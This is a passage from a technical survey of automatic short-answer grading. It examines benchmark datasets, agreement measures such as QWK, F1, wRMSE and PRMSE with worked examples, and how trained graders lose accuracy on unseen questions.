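To check the labels, three master's students reviewed 300 answers, 100 from each level. They judged 98% of the labels correct, with an average kappa of 0.65 between pairs of reviewers. They seem to have reviewed existing labels instead of marking the answers from scratch. People are more likely to accept a plausible grade than to give the same grade independently, so the 98% probably overstates how often a second marker would have agreed with the first.

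(The similar names of SAF and EngSAF can mislead. Both come with written feedback for each answer, but people wrote SAF's, whereas Google's Gemini model generated EngSAF's from the human mark.)

### What the datasets leave untested

ASAP-SAS has more than 2,200 answers per question, and SciEntsBank has 55. Each ASAP-SAS question has about 1,700 training answers, so a researcher can train a separate grader for each question or study how accuracy grows with the number of marked answers. SciEntsBank's training questions have 37 answers each on average, so a grader has to learn mostly from answers to other questions.

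SciEntsBank provides much more evidence about performance on new questions than ASAP-SAS, although it has fewer than half as many answers. Under the clustering formula from the previous section, with the same assumed correlation of 0.05, the 10,804 answers in SciEntsBank are equivalent to about 2,900 independent answers, and the 22,267 in ASAP-SAS to about 200. ISTUDIO and PT-ASAG have the same weakness as ASAP-SAS because they contain only six and eight questions, respectively.

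Mohler has a reasonable number of questions but few answers per question, about 28. For the 2011 paper, the researchers graded each assignment or examination with a model trained on the others, which tested transfer to new questions but not to new students. If later researchers shuffle all the answers before splitting them and report a higher score, some of the improvement may come from the easier split.

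The datasets also cover a narrow range of subjects. The four with a UQ set in the table (SciEntsBank, Beetle, EngSAF and ALICE) are all about science, engineering or mathematics, so they don't show how a grader would handle a new question in history or religious studies, where an acceptable answer may be much less predictable. Seven of the ten datasets in the table contain English answers, six of them exclusively. By Haller and colleagues' figures, the average answer is 10 words long in Beetle, 13 in SciEntsBank, 18 in Mohler and 42 in ASAP-SAS, so a grader that moves from Beetle to ASAP-SAS has to grade answers about four times as long on average.

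Skewed grades can make a weak grader look useful. The average grade in the Mohler dataset is about 4.2 out of 5. A program that ignores the student's answer and predicts the question's average grade has a root mean square error (a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight) of 1.10 points. The best system in the 2011 paper, which compared grammar and meaning, only reduced this to 0.98. ASAP-SAS is skewed toward low grades, with only 22% of the training answers fully correct.

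SciEntsBank is more balanced, partly because its creators dropped questions with very lopsided labels, their most common reason for removing a question. That makes sense for a benchmark, because such questions barely help distinguish good graders from bad ones. But real tests contain them, and Mohler includes one on which every student got full marks. On a question like that, the main risk is that the program marks down correct answers, and SciEntsBank gives little information about how often that would happen.

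Non-answers, labelled "non-domain", are rare in SciEntsBank for a similar reason. The original researchers had removed most of them, leaving 23 in the training data, three in UA, none in UQ and 20 in UD. The competition's organisers left this label out when they averaged 5-way scores across labels. A school would probably see blank or joking answers every day, but in the SemEval data only Beetle, with 258 non-domain answers, has enough for a meaningful test.

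Most of these datasets have no rubric. Of the six benchmarks in Sun and colleagues' paper on rubric spans, only ASAP-SAS and ALICE came with one, so the team had language models write a description of each level for the other four. A rubric-based grader can therefore run on all six, but the human markers never used the generated descriptions. Where a generated rubric is stricter or more lenient than the markers were, a program that follows it will lose accuracy. ASAP-SAS lacked reference answers, so the team generated those.

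The last limitation is the datasets' age. Mohler dates from 2009 and 2011, and SciEntsBank and Beetle from 2013. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a benchmark that combines 14 essay and short-answer datasets, lists Mohler as not public, but at least two copies are on Hugging Face with grades. Language models may therefore have been pretrained on its answers, as they may have been on SciEntsBank's. A new dataset avoids this problem only for models trained before its release, so even ALICE will lose this advantage within a few model generations.

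## Measuring agreement with human graders across different scales

A benchmark result is usually a single number that measures how closely an automated grader's scores match human scores. Papers that use the SemEval labels tend to report F1, those on ASAP-SAS report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), and those on Mohler often report an average error in points. Each measure captures a different aspect of agreement, and some change with the grading scale even when the grader stays the same.

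### One table, seven measures

Suppose a program grades 100 answers to a question with three levels, like the bulb question. The counts are invented.

| | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human level 0 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| Human level 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| Human level 2 | 2 | 6 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 41 | 18 | 41 | 100 |

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
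| Accuracy | answers on the diagonal / *N* | 0.70 |
| F1 for one level | 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) | 0.79, 0.32, 0.79 |
| Macro-F1 | Σ F1<sub>*k*</sub> / *K* | 0.63 |
| Weighted F1 | Σ *n*<sub>*k*</sub> F1<sub>*k*</sub> / *N* | 0.70 |
| QWK | 1 − Σ (*i* − *j*)² *O*<sub>*ij*</sub> / Σ (*i* − *j*)² *E*<sub>*ij*</sub> | 0.74 |
| Pearson correlation (*r*) | cov(*y*, *ŷ*) / (σ<sub>*y*</sub> σ<sub>*ŷ*</sub>) | 0.74 |
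| Root mean square error (RMSE) | √(Σ (*y* − *ŷ*)² / *N*) | 0.65 levels |

*N* is the number of answers, *K* the number of levels and *n*<sub>*k*</sub> the number of answers that people put at level *k*. Precision (*P*) is the share of the program's predictions of a level that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of the answers people put at that level that the program also puts there. For level 1, precision is 6/18 and recall is 6/20, which gives an F1 of 0.32. In the last two rows, *y* is the human score, *ŷ* the predicted score, σ a standard deviation and cov the covariance, which is positive when the two scores rise and fall together.

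QWK compares the actual disagreement with that expected by chance. *O*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the number of answers with human level *i* and predicted level *j*. The table has 26 errors of one level, each weighted 1, and four errors of two levels, each weighted 4, so the weighted total is 42. *E*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the count we would expect if the program had assigned the same 41 zeros, 18 ones and 41 twos at random. For human level 0 and predicted level 2, that is 40 × 41 / 100 = 16.4. The weighted total expected by chance is 162, so QWK is 1 − 42/162 = 0.74.

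Accuracy and weighted F1 depend mostly on results for the common labels. Dzikovska and colleagues included a baseline that gives every answer the most frequent label. Of Beetle's 439 unseen answers, 176 are correct, so labelling everything "correct" gives an accuracy of 0.40 and a weighted F1 of 0.23. Macro-F1 is only 0.11, because it counts all five labels equally and four of them have an F1 of zero.

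Because macro-F1 weights every label equally, a rare or missing label can distort the score. SciEntsBank's unseen-questions set has no non-domain answers, so software that counts the missing label as a zero would give a perfect grader a 5-way macro-F1 of 0.80. The names of the averages can also be confusing. Dzikovska and colleagues called weighted F1 "microaverage" in their 2012 paper, but in a task with one label per answer, the usual micro-averaged F1 is the same as accuracy.

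None of the F1 measures takes the order of the levels into account, so marking a 0 as a 2 counts the same as marking it as a 1. QWK does, but it penalises near misses only lightly. If the program graded all 20 level-1 answers correctly and nothing else changed, F1 on that level would rise from 0.32 to 0.77 and macro-F1 from 0.63 to 0.83, but QWK would rise only from 0.74 to 0.81. A grader can therefore have a respectable QWK and still be poor at recognising half-right answers.

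Pearson correlation measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and ignores whether they are equal. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, object that it can be high even if every prediction is too high by the same number of points. QWK does penalise this, as a formula used by Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, makes clear:

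QWK ≈ *r* × 2σ<sub>*y*</sub>σ<sub>*ŷ*</sub> / (σ<sub>*y*</sub>² + σ<sub>*ŷ*</sub>² + (μ<sub>*y*</sub> − μ<sub>*ŷ*</sub>)²)

Here μ is a mean. The fraction is 1 if the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, and smaller otherwise. If human scores have a standard deviation of one point and a program always gives one point too few, the correlation is 1, QWK is 0.67 and accuracy is 0.

Dzikovska and colleagues found that only a few systems in the SemEval competition changed places in the ranking when the measure changed. But they compared the systems on the same answers with the same labels, and most of the difficulties below arise when the answers or the labels differ.

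### Merging levels

A 2-way version of the invented test merges levels 0 and 1 into "not correct". The predictions stay the same.

| | Predicted not correct | Predicted correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: not correct | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Human: correct | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

| Measure | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
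| QWK | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Accuracy rises because 13 of the 30 errors were confusions between levels 0 and 1, which no longer count. QWK falls because chance disagreement shrinks proportionally more than actual disagreement. On three levels, most of the program's errors were off by only one level, while assigning scores at random produced many two-level errors, which QWK weights more heavily. On two levels, every error has the same weight.

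Merging two of the labels in a 3-way test can raise a program's accuracy without changing the program, so scores on the 2-way and 3-way versions can't be compared directly. A grader with an accuracy of 0.83 on the 2-way task could be identical to one with 0.70 on the 3-way task. A researcher with the full 3-way table of human and program grades can merge it to make a fair comparison, but nobody can recover the 3-way table from the 2-way one.

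### Two different tasks called "3-way"

Even two 3-way scores on SciEntsBank or Beetle may not be comparable, because Sun and colleagues regrouped the SemEval labels to match other short-answer benchmarks.

| 5-way label | Original 3-way | Remapped 3-way |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Partially correct, incomplete | Incorrect | Partially correct |
| Contradictory | Contradictory | Incorrect |
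| Irrelevant | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Non-domain | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Comparing two imaginary graders on SciEntsBank's unseen answers shows how much this matters. Grader A labels all 58 contradictory answers irrelevant, grader B labels all 113 partially correct answers irrelevant, and neither makes any other mistakes.

| Macro-F1 | Original 3-way | Remapped 3-way |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A, blind to contradictions | 0.63 | 1.00 |
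| Grader B, blind to partial answers | 1.00 | 0.59 |

Each grader agrees perfectly with one version of the labels and poorly with the other. QWK and RMSE make sense only for the remapped labels, because the original three don't form an ordered scale. When a paper doesn't say which version it used, readers can usually tell from the label counts.

### Rescaling to 0 to 1

RMSE is in points, so an error of 0.5 is large on a two-point question and small on a 100-point one. The usual remedy is to rescale every score:

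rescaled score = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The *ASAG2024* benchmark (Meyer, Breuer and Fürst, 2024) combines seven English datasets and about 19,000 answers. The datasets' original grading scales include 0 to 2, 0 to 5 and 0 to 100.

Grades rescaled to a common range can still mean different things. A mark of 0.5 might mean that a student gave one of two required facts, or that a lenient marker gave partial credit for a vague answer. It might be a pass in one course and a fail in another. The mean rescaled grade is 0.81 in ASAG2024's Mohler data and 0.28 in its data from a course on language processing. The students, the questions or the markers could explain the difference, and the rescaled marks aren't enough to separate their effects.

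The problem is worse when the original scale wasn't numerical. ASAG2024 lists Beetle as having four categories, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The label counts in Beetle's training data give these figures if a correct answer is worth 1, a partially correct one 2/3, a contradictory one 1/3 and anything else 0. So it seems that Dan would get a third of the marks for contradicting the reference answer by saying the second bulb would get brighter, while a student who wrote something true but irrelevant would get nothing. If a grader gave Dan 0, its error would be 0.33.

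### An error measure for lopsided grades

As with the Mohler grades, a program that ignores the answers can look useful if most students do well. Suppose that, after rescaling, 80 of 100 answers have a grade of 1, ten have 0.5 and ten have 0, so the mean is 0.85. One program predicts 0.85 for every answer. Another puts the answers in exactly the right order but keeps its predictions within a narrow range, giving 0.65 to the best answers, 0.5 to the middle ones and 0.35 to the worst.

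| | Always predicts the mean | Timid grader |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Weighted RMSE | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The program that ignores the answers has a slightly lower plain RMSE because its error of only 0.15 on the 80 good answers outweighs its error of 0.85 on the ten bad ones.

Meyer and colleagues therefore use a weighted error, wRMSE:

wRMSE = √(Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub>)²)

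This method divides the scale into ten ranges of 0.1 and gives each a tenth of the total weight, which the answers in that range share. If a range is empty, the ranges that contain answers split its weight equally. In the example, only three ranges contain answers, so each gets a third of the weight. The mean predictor's score is then √((0.15² + 0.35² + 0.85²) / 3) = 0.54.

The effect on real data is similar. The Mohler grades in ASAG2024 have a standard deviation of 0.24, so a program that always predicts their mean has a plain RMSE of 0.24. The same program's weighted error is 0.43.

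With this weighting, each of the ten bad answers in the example counts eight times as much as a good one, so a few doubtful human marks at the bottom of the scale could change the result a lot. wRMSE also does not estimate how far off a typical student's mark will be, since the typical student is in the crowded range. Plain RMSE is still the right measure for that, provided the paper also reports the mean predictor's error.

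### How the answers themselves change QWK

All 890 results that Hardy (2026) collected in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* from studies of language models on ASAP-SAS used quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) as the outcome, so its weaknesses affect much of the field. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, tested QWK on essay data and artificial data and found that it can be unstable or misleading depending on the number of texts, the imbalance between score levels and the range of the scale. QWK works the same way for short answers, where small classes and unevenly distributed marks are common.

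Suppose that in a class of 20, 18 students earn 2 points and two earn 0. If a program's only mistake is to give a 2 to one of the two students who earned 0, its accuracy falls from 100% to 95%, but its QWK falls from 1 to 0.64. If every student earns full marks, as on one of the Mohler questions, QWK is 0 when the program makes any mistake and undefined when it makes none.

A wider range of scores tends to raise QWK. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena) gives a small example in which two markers swap the scores 1 and 2 on two answers but agree on a third. QWK is 0.50 if the third answer scores 3 and just under 0.79 if it scores 4, although the disagreement is the same. Yannakoudakis and Cummins cite earlier work in which QWK rose with the number of score levels, especially between two and five levels, the range that covers most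 short-answer scales.

QWK also depends on where on the scale the agreements fall. Doewes and colleagues started from an essay grader's results on a scale from 0 to 3 and altered the counts so that most agreements were on a score of 1, which gave a QWK of 0.60. When they moved those agreements to the end of the scale, QWK rose to 0.86, with the same number of correct predictions. A grader tested on one question with mostly middling answers and another with mostly very good or very bad ones could therefore get very different values for equally accurate grading. This complicates comparing results on unseen answers with results on unseen questions if the two test sets have different mixes of scores.

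Albatarni and Elsayed recommend variants of Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the unweighted form that Yannakoudakis and Cummins describe, chance agreement is

*P*<sub>*e*</sub> = Σ π<sub>*k*</sub>(1 − π<sub>*k*</sub>) / (*K* − 1)

where π<sub>*k*</sub> is the average of the two graders' rates of using level *k*. The coefficient is then (*P*<sub>*a*</sub> − *P*<sub>*e*</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>*e*</sub>), with *P*<sub>*a*</sub> the observed agreement. They compare two pass-or-fail tests on which a program agrees with the human marks 80% of the time. On the test with equal numbers of passes and fails, kappa and Gwet's coefficient are both 0.60. On the test with 80% passes, kappa drops to 0.49, while Gwet's coefficient rises to 0.67.

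That rise is also a weakness. On the second test, a program that passes everyone also agrees with 80% of the human marks. Its kappa is 0, but its Gwet coefficient is 0.76, higher than that of the program that reads the answers. This is the wrong ranking for a school that wants to find struggling students. No single coefficient is safe to rely on here, and the full table of human and predicted levels is more useful.

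The average QWK over several questions depends on how it is calculated. Hardy first applies Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + κ) / (1 − κ)), where κ is the QWK value, because sampling error behaves differently for values near 1 than for values near 0. For two questions with QWK values of 0.50 and 0.90, the plain average is 0.70, while averaging the transformed values and converting back gives 0.77. Pooling all the answers before calculating QWK can give yet another result, because it also rewards a program for predicting higher scores on easier questions. Even a program that ignores the answers and predicts each question's average score can get a pooled QWK well above 0.

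### The 0.70 threshold

Developers often treat a QWK or correlation of 0.70 as good enough for use. In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) trace this rule to a framework that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. The reasoning is that at 0.70, the automated scores account for about half the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49). Under the same framework, agreement between program and human should be less than 0.10 below agreement between two humans, and the mean automated and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

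The cutoff at half the variance is only a convention. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, call the choice of kappa thresholds "rather arbitrary" and note that Williamson and colleagues meant 0.70 for high-stakes tests. For their own low-stakes science questions, they used an older set of bands in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "good". The American testing organisation ETS says in its *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) that there is generally no single acceptable threshold. The right one depends on the design of the test and on how the scores affect students.

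With a fixed threshold, a grader can also pass on one scale and fail on another, because QWK depends on the scale. The invented grader passes with 0.74 on three levels and fails with 0.65 on two. Doewes and colleagues found the same problem with real essays that two people had marked. For one essay question, a simple regression model had a QWK of 0.66 when the target was the mean of the two marks and 0.74 when it was their sum. The essays and human marks were the same in both cases, so a developer could have got the model accepted by adding the marks instead of averaging them.

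### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Papers often compare an automated grader's result with the agreement between two human markers. This is sensible, since a result of 0.70 is close to human agreement when two teachers agree at 0.72 but well below it when they agree at 0.95. However, a program could score higher than the human figure.

Uto treats each mark as a true score, the average that many markers would give, plus a random error. Two markers can disagree because of either one's error, but a program that predicted the true score perfectly would add no error, so it would agree with either marker better than they agree with each other. If two equally reliable markers correlate at ρ, such a program would correlate with one marker at √ρ and with the mean of both at √(2ρ / (1 + ρ)). For ρ = 0.72, these upper limits are 0.85 and about 0.91.

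Real programs have agreed with human marks more closely than two human markers agreed with each other. On one essay question, Uto reports a QWK of 0.721 between the two markers. Against their combined marks, a fine-tuned version of BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, reached 0.803, and a stronger model reached 0.856. The estimated ceiling was 0.915. Uto also estimates that a program with as much random error as one human marker would score 0.777, so beating 0.721 is weaker evidence of human-level marking than it looks. Uto's data are essays, but he states that the method applies to short answers in the same way.

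The calculation assumes that the markers' errors are independent. If both markers favour long answers, averaging their marks won't remove the bias, and the true ceiling may be lower than the calculated one. A program trained on their marks may also learn to favour long answers, and its agreement with them would partly reflect the shared bias.

Agreement between human graders on a question doesn't show how hard the question is for a program to grade. Hardy found that human agreement had no detectable effect on language models' results on ASAP-SAS, and some of the questions that people scored most consistently were among the hardest for the models.

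Unreliable marks also distort comparisons between datasets. In a simulation with 10,000 responses, *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) compared one fixed set of automated scores with different pairs of simulated markers. The scores' correlation with the pair's average mark was 0.69 when the markers agreed poorly and 0.86 when they agreed well. Subtracting program-human agreement from human-human agreement did not remove the distortion, because the difference ranged from −0.05 to −0.30.

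Their alternative is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which estimates how well a program predicts the true scores:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

True scores can't be observed, but if two people mark some of the answers, their disagreements show how much of the variance is marking error. In the invented table, the mean squared error is 0.42 and the variance of the human levels is 0.80. Suppose the error variance, estimated using a second marker's levels, is 0.12. Subtracting it from both figures leaves 0.30 and 0.68, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.30/0.68 = 0.56. Without the correction, it would be 1 − 0.42/0.80 = 0.48.

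PRMSE has no accepted threshold yet, and it can contradict the older measures. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with a QWK of 0.86, almost no difference in mean scores and a PRMSE of just 0.25. PRMSE also requires two independent marks for at least some answers. The Mohler dataset has these for every answer, but some datasets, such as the public copy of SciEntsBank, have only one final label per answer.

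## Graders trained on marked answers, and how far they fall on new questions

Most published graders learn from marked answers, without a rubric. How well they grade answers to a new question depends on what they learned from the old ones, such as which words earned marks or how to compare two texts.

### One classifier per question, or one model for all questions

The simplest design trains a separate classifier for each question. Zesch, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *UKP-BIU*, did this for the unseen-answers (UA) sets in the SemEval competition, with a method called naive Bayes. Their entry also used other features, but the part that relies on words works roughly like this:

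1. The program takes the marked answers to one question and notes which words, and which sequences of two or three words, each answer contains. Zesch and colleagues kept the 750 most frequent.
2. It counts how often each of these occurs under each label. Suppose "gap" appears in 12 of 20 correct answers to the bulb question and in one of 20 incorrect ones. It is then 12 times as common in correct answers.
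3. For a new answer, the program starts from how common each label is for this question. Here correct and incorrect answers are equally common, so the odds start at 1 to 1.
4. It multiplies the odds by the ratio for each word. An answer with "gap" moves to 12 to 1 in favour of "correct", and other words push the odds up or down from there.

A new question has no marked answers, so the program has nothing to train a classifier on. A classifier trained on another question will run, but it will give credit for words that suit that other question. Zesch and colleagues therefore trained on related questions for the unseen-questions (UQ) set and on the whole dataset for the unseen-domains (UD) set.

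The alternative is a single model that compares any student answer with its reference answer. Ott, Ziai and colleagues (2013), in *CoMeT*, describe one called CoMiC:

1. Standard language software finds the dictionary form of each word, its synonyms and its grammatical role, in both the student's answer and the reference answer.
2. The program ignores words that the student repeated from the question. It links the remaining words and phrases to matching ones in the reference answer. Two words can match because they are identical, have the same dictionary form or are synonyms.
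3. It reduces the links to 13 numbers, such as the share of the reference answer's keywords that have a partner in the student's answer.
4. A decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers) learns from the marked answers to all the questions which numbers go with which label.

The decision tree never receives the words themselves, so CoMiC can grade any question that has a reference answer. But it can only find matches that its synonym lists and similarity measures cover, so it would probably miss that Ben's "no way round" means a gap in the circuit.

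Ignoring the question's words can also make grading worse. *Get Semantic With Me!* (Padó, 2016) gives an example from Beetle, in which a question asks why some terminals are in the same state as the negative battery terminal. The reference answer says that terminals 1, 2 and 3 are connected to the negative battery terminal. Without the question's words, little remains of this answer except the numbers and "connected to", which match a wrong answer about the positive terminal equally well.

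### What the SemEval teams achieved

The table gives weighted F1 on the five-label task for some leading entries. ETS, the testing organisation, submitted three versions of its system. The overlap baseline is the organisers' word-matching program.

| Grader | Beetle UA | Beetle UQ | SciEntsBank UA | SciEntsBank UQ | SciEntsBank UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.249 |
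| Overlap baseline | 0.483 | 0.463 | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.396 |
| Median entry | 0.552 | 0.445 | 0.535 | 0.397 | 0.422 |
| CoMeT | 0.675 | 0.445 | 0.598 | 0.299 | 0.252 |
| SoftCardinality | 0.558 | 0.450 | 0.537 | 0.492 | 0.471 |
| ETS, run 1 | 0.552 | 0.547 | 0.535 | 0.487 | 0.447 |
| ETS, run 2 | 0.705 | 0.614 | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.434 |
| ETS, run 3 | 0.700 | 0.586 | 0.640 | 0.411 | 0.414 |

On new answers to questions used in training, the median entry beat the overlap baseline by 0.07 on Beetle and 0.10 on SciEntsBank. On new questions, it was slightly worse than the baseline in both datasets. When the task was only to separate correct from incorrect answers, no entry beat the baseline on Beetle's new questions.

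No system did best on every test set. ETS's second run was significantly better than every other team's entry on Beetle's unseen-questions (UQ) set, but significantly worse than the overlap baseline on SciEntsBank's UQ set. SoftCardinality, which measures text overlap in a more refined way than the baseline, was among the best on SciEntsBank's new questions and subjects but mostly failed to beat the baseline significantly on Beetle.

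Dzikovska and colleagues estimated the drop by comparing the best score on each set. On SciEntsBank, the best five-label score falls by 0.13 from UA to UQ, and the best two-label score by 0.03. These figures understate the risk to a school because the best scores on the two sets come from different systems. A school that chose ETS's second run for its strong UA results would see the score fall by 0.27 on new questions, compared with less than 0.05 for SoftCardinality.

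Part of CoMeT's collapse came from a programming error in one component, which Ott and colleagues later found. Fixing it raised CoMeT's accuracy on SciEntsBank's unseen questions in the two-label task from 60.3% to 65.4%, still below the overlap baseline's 67.4%.

### How the ETS system used both general and question-specific evidence

Heilman and Madnani wanted one system that would use marked answers when they were available and still work without them. They used Hal Daumé III's domain adaptation technique. Their model, a logistic regression, adds up a weight for each feature of an answer. It keeps three copies of each feature such as "contains the word *battery*", each with its own weight: one general, one for the subject and one for the question.

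| Answer to grade | Active copies |
|---|---|
| New answer to a training question | General, subject, question |
| Answer to a new question in a training subject | General, subject |
| Answer to a question in a new subject | General |

If "battery" signals a correct answer to one question and an incorrect answer to another, its two question-specific copies can take opposite weights while its general copy stays near zero. The word then has little influence on the grade for a new question. If a word tends to go with correct answers across questions, its general copy can take most of the weight. Measures of similarity to a reference answer have only a general copy because they depend less on the question.

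The separation is imperfect for words that occur in the answers to only one training question. The training procedure penalises the sum of the squared weights, and for such a word the three copies are always active together. If the data call for a total weight of *w*, the model therefore minimises

*g*² + *s*² + *q*², subject to *g* + *s* + *q* = *w*,

where *g*, *s* and *q* are the general, subject and question weights. The minimum is at *g* = *s* = *q* = *w*/3. A phrase with a total weight of 1.2 on the bulb question would then keep 0.8 on another electricity question and 0.4 on a question about plants, although the model has no evidence that it means anything there.

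This may help explain why Run 2, which relied heavily on word features, scored lower on SciEntsBank's new questions in familiar subjects (UQ, 0.356) than on its questions in new subjects (UD, 0.434). Ott and colleagues were puzzled to see the same pattern in many entries. In the ETS model, at least, misplaced weights in the subject copy apply to the UQ set but not to the UD set. Heilman and Madnani did not test this explanation, and the gap could also reflect the different questions in the two sets.

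### Fine-tuned transformers raised the scores but kept the gap

From 2019, researchers replaced hand-built features with transformers, neural networks that relate every word in a text to every other word. Sung, Dhamecha and colleagues (2019), in *Pre-Training BERT on Domain Resources for Short Answer Grading*, build a grader by joining the reference answer and the student's answer into one sequence, with a marker between them. The pretrained model BERT turns the sequence into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns those into a label. Fine-tuning adjusts both BERT and the final layer. This is still the second design, a general comparison of two texts, but the model learns what to compare.

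In 2020, Camus and Filighera fine-tuned a range of these models on SciEntsBank with the original three labels (*Investigating Transformers for Automatic Short Answer Grading*). The table gives macro-F1 scores. The BERT figures are for an earlier grader by Sung's team, and RoBERTa is a later relative of BERT.

| Grader | UA | UQ | UD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap baseline, 2013 | 0.405 | 0.390 | 0.416 |
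| SoftCardinality, 2013 | 0.555 | 0.469 | 0.486 |
| ETS, run 2, 2013 | 0.643 | 0.389 | 0.367 |
| BERT, 2019 | 0.720 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| RoBERTa-large, 2020 | 0.755 | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| RoBERTa-large with entailment training, 2020 | 0.783 | 0.657 | 0.708 |

(Sun and colleagues' newer SciEntsBank results use the remapped three labels, so they don't belong in the same table.)

The overlap baseline hardly changes across the three sets, which suggests that the new questions were not much harder. The transformers' drop of 0.13 to 0.15 from UA to UQ is therefore mostly a failure to transfer. ETS's second run scored lower on UA and dropped about twice as much.

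Accuracy improved less. SoftCardinality labelled 65.2% of the answers to unseen questions correctly in 2013. Seven years later, RoBERTa-large labelled 64.1% correctly, or 66.4% with entailment training. Macro-F1 rose much more because it gives each label equal weight. Most of its gain probably came from contradictory answers, which make up only 64 of the 733 answers to unseen questions. A tutoring program needs to recognise these, but a teacher counting wrong marks on a new test would barely notice the difference. Accuracy improved more on unseen subjects, from 63.7% to 71.8%.

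Before fine-tuning on student answers, the model was trained on entailment using MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Those labels resemble "correct", "contradictory" and "incorrect", so the model had already been trained on a similar comparison with text from many sources. The entailment training added 0.028 on UA, 0.030 on UQ and 0.052 on UD. It therefore narrowed the gap between UA and new subjects (UD) but left the gap between UA and new questions (UQ) almost unchanged.

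The UQ and UD scores are also less precise than they look. Padó counts 16 questions in SciEntsBank's UQ set, which leaves 46 for UD. The 733 UQ answers are equivalent to about 230 independent ones, using the clustering formula from the section on test splits and the same assumed correlation of 0.05. That gives an accuracy of 64% a margin of error of about six percentage points, so RoBERTa-large's slightly better result on new subjects than on new questions could easily be due to chance.

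### Changes that did not help on new questions

Some changes made no difference on old questions and a large one on new questions. These are macro-F1 scores from the same experiments on SciEntsBank:

| Model | UA | UQ | UD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.732 | 0.617 | 0.625 |
| Distilled RoBERTa | 0.732 | 0.552 | 0.556 |
| Multilingual RoBERTa-base | 0.738 | 0.579 | 0.544 |

The distilled model is a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one. Camus and Filighera consider such models good enough where computing power is limited. That is reasonable for a fixed set of questions, but the three models' UA scores give no reason to prefer RoBERTa-base, which is the best of them on new questions and subjects.

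Adding a German translation of the training data to the entailment-trained model raised its English UA score from 0.783 to 0.791 but lowered UQ from 0.657 to 0.653 and UD from 0.708 to 0.691.

Extra pretraining on textbooks helped only in the subjects they covered. Before fine-tuning, Sung and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining on 1.1 million words from textbooks on physiology and American government. Macro-F1 rose from 81.4 to 82.3 in physiology and from 74.6 to 76.3 in government, but fell by 0.6 and 1.0 points in two psychology courses whose textbooks they had left out. The fine-tuning data still included marked answers from psychology, so this experiment doesn't measure performance on an unseen subject in SemEval's sense. It does suggest that extra pretraining on some subjects can slightly lower a model's scores in others.

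### The same drop in engineering courses

The drop also appears in university exams, with much larger models. Using EngSAF, Aggarwal and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to assign one of three levels and write feedback. The best, Mistral-7B, had an accuracy of 75.4% on unseen answers and 58.7% on unseen questions. This is a drop of 16.7 percentage points, which the paper describes as about 23% because it measures the drop relative to the higher score.

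A different mix of grades can't explain the drop, because a program that always answered "correct" would be right on 41% of the UA answers and 42% of the UQ answers, by the dataset's label counts. Mistral's advantage over that program shrinks from 34 points on UA to 17 on UQ.

Harder questions could still explain part of the drop. Aggarwal and colleagues also prompted two language models without training them, but only on the UA set, reasoning that every question is unseen for an untrained model. For that same reason, any difference between these models' scores on the two sets would have shown how much harder the new questions were.

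As in the evaluation of the earlier SAF dataset, they also trained each model with and without the question text. Including it raised Mistral's accuracy by 2.6 points on old questions and by 4.0 on new ones. The larger gain on new questions makes sense because a model can learn what an old question asks from its marked answers, but for a new one it has only the text. A reference answer such as "the highest order of any stream in the basin" is hard to apply without knowing what the student had to explain.

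The team then used the model in a real end-of-semester exam and reported 92.5% accuracy, far above either test score. The exam had only two short-answer questions, with 25 sampled answers each, so the result depends heavily on which questions were used. Three teaching assistants judged whether the model's labels were right. As with the dataset's own quality check, people reviewing a proposed grade tend to accept it more often than they would have chosen it themselves. For both reasons, the 58.7% is a better guide to how the model would do on the next exam.

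### Question-specific vocabulary

The best-tested cause of the drop is that graders learn which words earned marks on particular questions. Ott and colleagues combined components of both kinds in their entry and report each one's accuracy in the two-label task. The bag-of-words component uses only the words in the student's answer and a code for the question.

| Accuracy | Beetle UA | Beetle UQ | SciEntsBank UA | SciEntsBank UQ | SciEntsBank UD |
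|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "incorrect" | 59.9% | 58.0% | 56.9% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| Bag of words | 83.1% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| CoMiC | 76.1% | 70.6% | 68.0% | 66.3% | 68.0% |

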